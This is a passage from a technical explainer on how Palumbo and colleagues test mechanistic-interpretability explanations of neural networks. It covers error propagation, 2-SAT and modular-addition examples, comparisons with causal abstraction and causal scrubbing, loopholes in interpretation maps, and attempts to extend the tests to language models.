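Only the prefix tests let a mistake in one program step carry forward to the next, so a program can do well on every component test and still fail as a whole. Palumbo and colleagues worked out how far the results of the two kinds of test can differ.

### How errors build up

Suppose that each component fails the equivalence test (Axiom 2) at a rate of at most ε₀. For the first component, the prefix test (Axiom 1) is the same test, so the same limit applies. If an input passes the prefix test at cut i, the program's own state there equals the translated state of the network, so the next program step starts from the same state in both tests and returns the same result. If the input also passes the equivalence test at cut i + 1, it must then pass the prefix test there. Each further component therefore adds at most ε₀ to the prefix failure rate, which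 is at most iε₀ after i components.

With ε₀ = 0.01, this limit is 3% after three components and 100% after 100 components, at which point it guarantees nothing. Even if failures at different components were independent, a match would be guaranteed on only about 37% of inputs (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The limit can also be much too high. For the 2-SAT network with the decision-tree descriptions, the three component failure rates add up to about 0.186, but the full program's output differs from the network's at a rate of 0.0128, because most mistakes about individual neurons don't change the result of the final OR.

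For replaceability, good component scores guarantee nothing about the prefix scores. Imagine a faulty parser that negates the first literal of every clause, and a γ₁ that negates it back before building the activations. Replacing the first component alone does no harm, because γ₁ repairs the mistake. Replacing the second component alone does no harm either, because α₁ reads the correct clauses from the real network. But if the program replaces both, the faulty clauses go straight from the parser to the evaluator. The unsatisfiable formula

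(x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₀) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₀)

then becomes one that is true whenever x₀ is False.

Palumbo and colleagues could derive the iε₀ limit for replaceability only under two strong assumptions. The first is that γ exactly reverses α, which rules out repairs of this kind. The second is that every component of the network is invertible, so that equal outputs imply equal states at every cut. Replaceability then amounts to equivalence, and the same argument applies. The 2-SAT network can't meet the second assumption because it maps many formulas to only two answers.

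They also measured error propagation directly, by replacing each clause in the parser's output with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this affects about 9.6% of formulas. The later components, with the decision-tree descriptions, scored as follows:

| Test | Original ε | ε with injected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second component, prefix equivalence | 0.182 | 0.212 |
| Second component, component equivalence | 0.182 | 0.182 |
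| Second component, prefix replaceability | 0.0128 | 0.0312 |
| Second component, component replaceability | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Third component, prefix equivalence | 0.0128 | 0.0315 |
| Third component, component equivalence | 0.00433 | 0.00433 |

The component scores stay the same because these tests bypass the faulty parser. The rise from 0.0128 to 0.0315 means roughly one in five of the affected formulas had a new mismatch in the final answer.

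Component tests would have given some sign of the fault, since the parser's equivalence score rose from 0.0000374 to 0.0942. But they don't show how much the fault affects the answer. Adding up the three component scores gives an upper limit of about 0.28, nine times the measured rate.

### A network that adds angles

Palumbo and colleagues also tested an explanation that other researchers had proposed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had trained a one-block transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. They described its computation in three steps:

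1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wₖa and wₖb. Here wₖ = 2πk/113, and k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Attention and the input layer of the MLP add the angles, using identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. The rest of the network computes cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, adds up the five frequencies, and picks the c with the highest total.

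For the correct answer, all five cosines are 1 and the total is 5. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. With all five frequencies, that answer's total is about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues had supported this account with evidence like the component tests, but none like the prefix tests. Palumbo and colleagues fitted linear maps for α and γ and reported an ε of 0.000335, which corresponds to no failures in about 8,900 cases. Those cases are about 70% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, a far larger share than any test set could cover for 2-SAT.

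This score depends on what counts as a match. The 2-SAT program uses clauses and Booleans, which are either the same or different. Sines and cosines vary continuously, and values computed in two ways almost never agree to the last digit, so without rounding, ε is 1 on both equivalence tests. Rounding to three decimal places was enough for the first component, but the second still had an ε of 1 even when rounded to one decimal place.

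That failure shows that the match is inexact, but not by how much, so it may be less severe than it looks. A state after the second component consists of ten numbers, and each must round to the same value as its counterpart. If the network's values were typically off by 0.05, each would round correctly about half the time, and all ten would match on only about one input in a thousand.

A measure of distance would be more informative. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion of this kind, which requires an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component's function to within a chosen tolerance. The paper presents a theoretical framework and does not apply it to this network.

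To get the passing score for the second component, Palumbo and colleagues instead treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on both the network's answer and the program's answer. They acknowledge that this limits what Axioms 1 and 2 can establish about internal behaviour. For the 2-SAT network, the same rule would count any two firing patterns that led to "satisfiable" as equal, and the implication-graph solver that fails equivalence on about half of all formulas would pass on nearly all of them. The rule is stricter for modular addition, which has 113 possible answers, but the equivalence tests still nearly repeat the replaceability tests.

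The weakness matters because a network can add angles in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda's algorithm "Clock" and found another, "Pizza", in networks with constant attention. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the MLP in a Pizza network produces the Clock values cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) multiplied by |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|. This factor is never zero when the modulus is 113. If the Clock program's last step received the Pizza values, it would still pick the right answer, because each of the five cosines would still peak there. A test that checks only the program's answers therefore cannot distinguish Clock states from Pizza states, although their values differ.

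Other evidence favours Clock for Nanda's network. Its logits do not depend on a − b the way Pizza's do. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), also report that most of its MLP neurons fit a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, as multiplication would require. The formula describes the neurons' output but not how they produce it. For Pizza networks, *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how the MLP produces its output as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a finite sum.

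*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract description for both types of network. It draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, which uses the factors of n to split a calculation modulo n into smaller independent ones. The split can only be approximate here because 113 is prime. Clock may be one of several valid levels of description.

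### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Two earlier methods also test explanations by intervening on a network. In causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. They make the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. In the 2-SAT network, for example, one could copy the vector for one formula's seventh clause into the run on another formula and check whether the network gives the answer for the altered formula.

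Causal scrubbing (Chan and colleagues, 2022) swaps activations only between inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation, such as two formulas with the same seventh clause. If the explanation is correct, the swaps should not change the network's behaviour.

Palumbo and colleagues argue that causal abstraction has a counterpart to α but not to γ, while causal scrubbing has a form of γ but no α. Both methods judge an explanation by outputs, without directly comparing internal states. But distributed alignment search, a common way to apply causal abstraction, has something like γ. Its map from activations to program variables is invertible, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), and the inverse returns the swapped values to the network. Those values still come from a real run on another input, whereas γ builds activations from the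 program's value alone.

An advantage of causal abstraction is that it tests whether changing an internal value changes the output as predicted, while Axioms 3 and 4 only test whether the output stays the same.

An example from Scheurer and colleagues (2023) shows why comparing states can help. Suppose a network stores 1/x, while the proposed explanation has it storing x, with later steps adjusted so that the outputs agree. Causal scrubbing swaps in values from inputs with the same x. These also have the same 1/x, so nothing changes and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. Palumbo and colleagues note that interchange intervention accuracy can't detect the error either. Axiom 1 can detect it if α is linear, because a straight line meets the curve of 1/x at no more than two points, so no linear map turns 1/x into x for more than two values of x. If α can be any function, it can compute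 the reciprocal, and the wrong explanation passes.

### Computation hidden in the maps

The same loophole could let a much larger error go undetected. Suppose the 2-SAT explanation enumerated assignments in α₁ instead of in the second component. The new α₁ would read the ten clauses as before, then evaluate them under all 32 assignments and return those that satisfy all ten. The program's first component would do the same, and its second component would only look up which neurons should fire. γ₁ would map back by finding ten clauses with exactly those solutions and writing their canonical vectors.

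In this explanation, the first block solves the formula, but the block actually only parses it. The equivalence scores would still be as good as before, because the program predicts the same neurons from the same clauses. Replaceability would probably be similar too, because γ₁ always gives the second block a formula with the right answer.

Palumbo and colleagues reply that analysts can restrict the maps, for instance to linear functions, and should prefer to keep complexity in the program, where a reader can see it. Their own maps are fairly simple. Their α₁ compares one vector at a time with a dictionary of clauses, so it cannot evaluate a whole formula. But the four axioms do not require the maps to be simple.

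Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every algorithm for a network's task has some invertible map that aligns the network with it perfectly, as causal abstraction requires. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that each layer preserves all information about the input, and that each layer can still lead to every output. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and an algorithm whose steps can be lined up with the network's layers. The theorem is not about the four axioms, but the altered α₁ exploits the same fact, which is that a sufficiently powerful map can compute any function of the input from a layer that still contains the whole input.

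Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, where a language model must complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom met, and Ann gave the key to" with "Tom". With flexible nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random, untrained weights. With linear maps, accuracy tracked the models' actual ability more closely. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that testing on different kinds of input is a useful safeguard.

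Restricting the maps to linear functions could rule out a correct explanation if a network stores information nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that do this, though it reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps can also make false explanations appear correct, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, with an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping states along the combined direction then makes it look as if gender determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". The researchers found similar spurious features in real models performing grammatical agreement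 and two-digit addition.

The four axioms would reject this explanation, because its program would output "are" for "the woman" when the network outputs "is". A subtler version could pass if the unconnected neuron recorded the subject's number instead. α could then read the number from that neuron, and γ could write it to the direction that controls the verb. Both maps would be linear and the program's answers would be correct, but α would be reading from a neuron that plays no part in the computation.

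Gauderis and colleagues offer a different remedy, which is to include the description of the interpretation map in an explanation's total length. Moving the enumeration into α₁ would then not make the explanation shorter. They regard the length of the map's description as subjective, however, and concentrate on simplifying the description of the model.

Palumbo and colleagues state two further axioms that do not rely on α or γ, but leave them for future work. Both involve a compiler that turns the program back into a neural network. The stronger axiom requires the compiled network to be identical to the trained one, including its weights. The weaker requires only the same architecture and number of parameters, which would show that such a network could run the program, but not that the trained network does.

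### Branching networks and language models

The four axioms treat a network as a chain, but the attention heads within a transformer block work in parallel. Palumbo and colleagues give two ways to handle this. One applies the tests to each node of a graph. The other puts each node after the nodes it depends on and passes all the values computed so far along a single chain.

Two parallel parts may carry the same information. If an explanation is wrong about both, replacing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, because the other still supplies what later parts need. Replacing several parts at once could reveal the error. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom that covers every possible combination, but say that nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its current form. The 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model have 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 10⁴³.

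Changing one part at a time can also make a part look necessary when it isn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a network that uses exclusive OR to combine the outputs of three components, x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing only one copy changes the result, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

Redundancy of this kind also occurs outside toy examples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studied a model of about GPT-2's size that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Removing both attention heads selected as part of the circuit left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct. A test that replaced those heads with almost anything would therefore have shown little effect.

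The only language-model case that Palumbo and colleagues discuss is a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Some of its heads detect that a name occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. Palumbo and colleagues show how to turn this into a head-by-head program, with dummy nodes for the heads that supposedly play no role. They did not run the tests, because the axioms need a complete program and the original account is incomplete. It does not specify how the network combines information from heads that do the same job, or whether the suppressing heads pass on the name itself, its position, or both. Trying to apply the axioms exposed these gaps in a well-known explanation, but nobody has yet shown the axioms working on a language model.

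In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test only whether two models work in the same way, which doesn't require a complete program. They alter parts of each model outside its known circuit, which should leave its method unchanged, and compare the variants' internal representations. On indirect object identification, the average similarity score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division. The method could extend an explanation from a small model to a larger one, but it can't establish that the explanation was right.

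Somani addresses a different limit, the reliance on samples. An automatic solver searches a specified set of inputs for a counterexample, and if none exists, the explanation is proved for that set. In one experiment, a program for tracking quotation marks agreed with all the examples used to develop it, but the solver found an input on which the program was wrong.

At GPT-2's scale, Somani could not verify a circuit in the original model because sparse circuits kept failing on a few new prompts and the attention calculations were too complex for the solver. Somani instead replaced an attention head with a small program, adjusted only the weights attached to it, and verified the resulting circuit on all 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to the modified network and does not establish that the original head carried out the same program.
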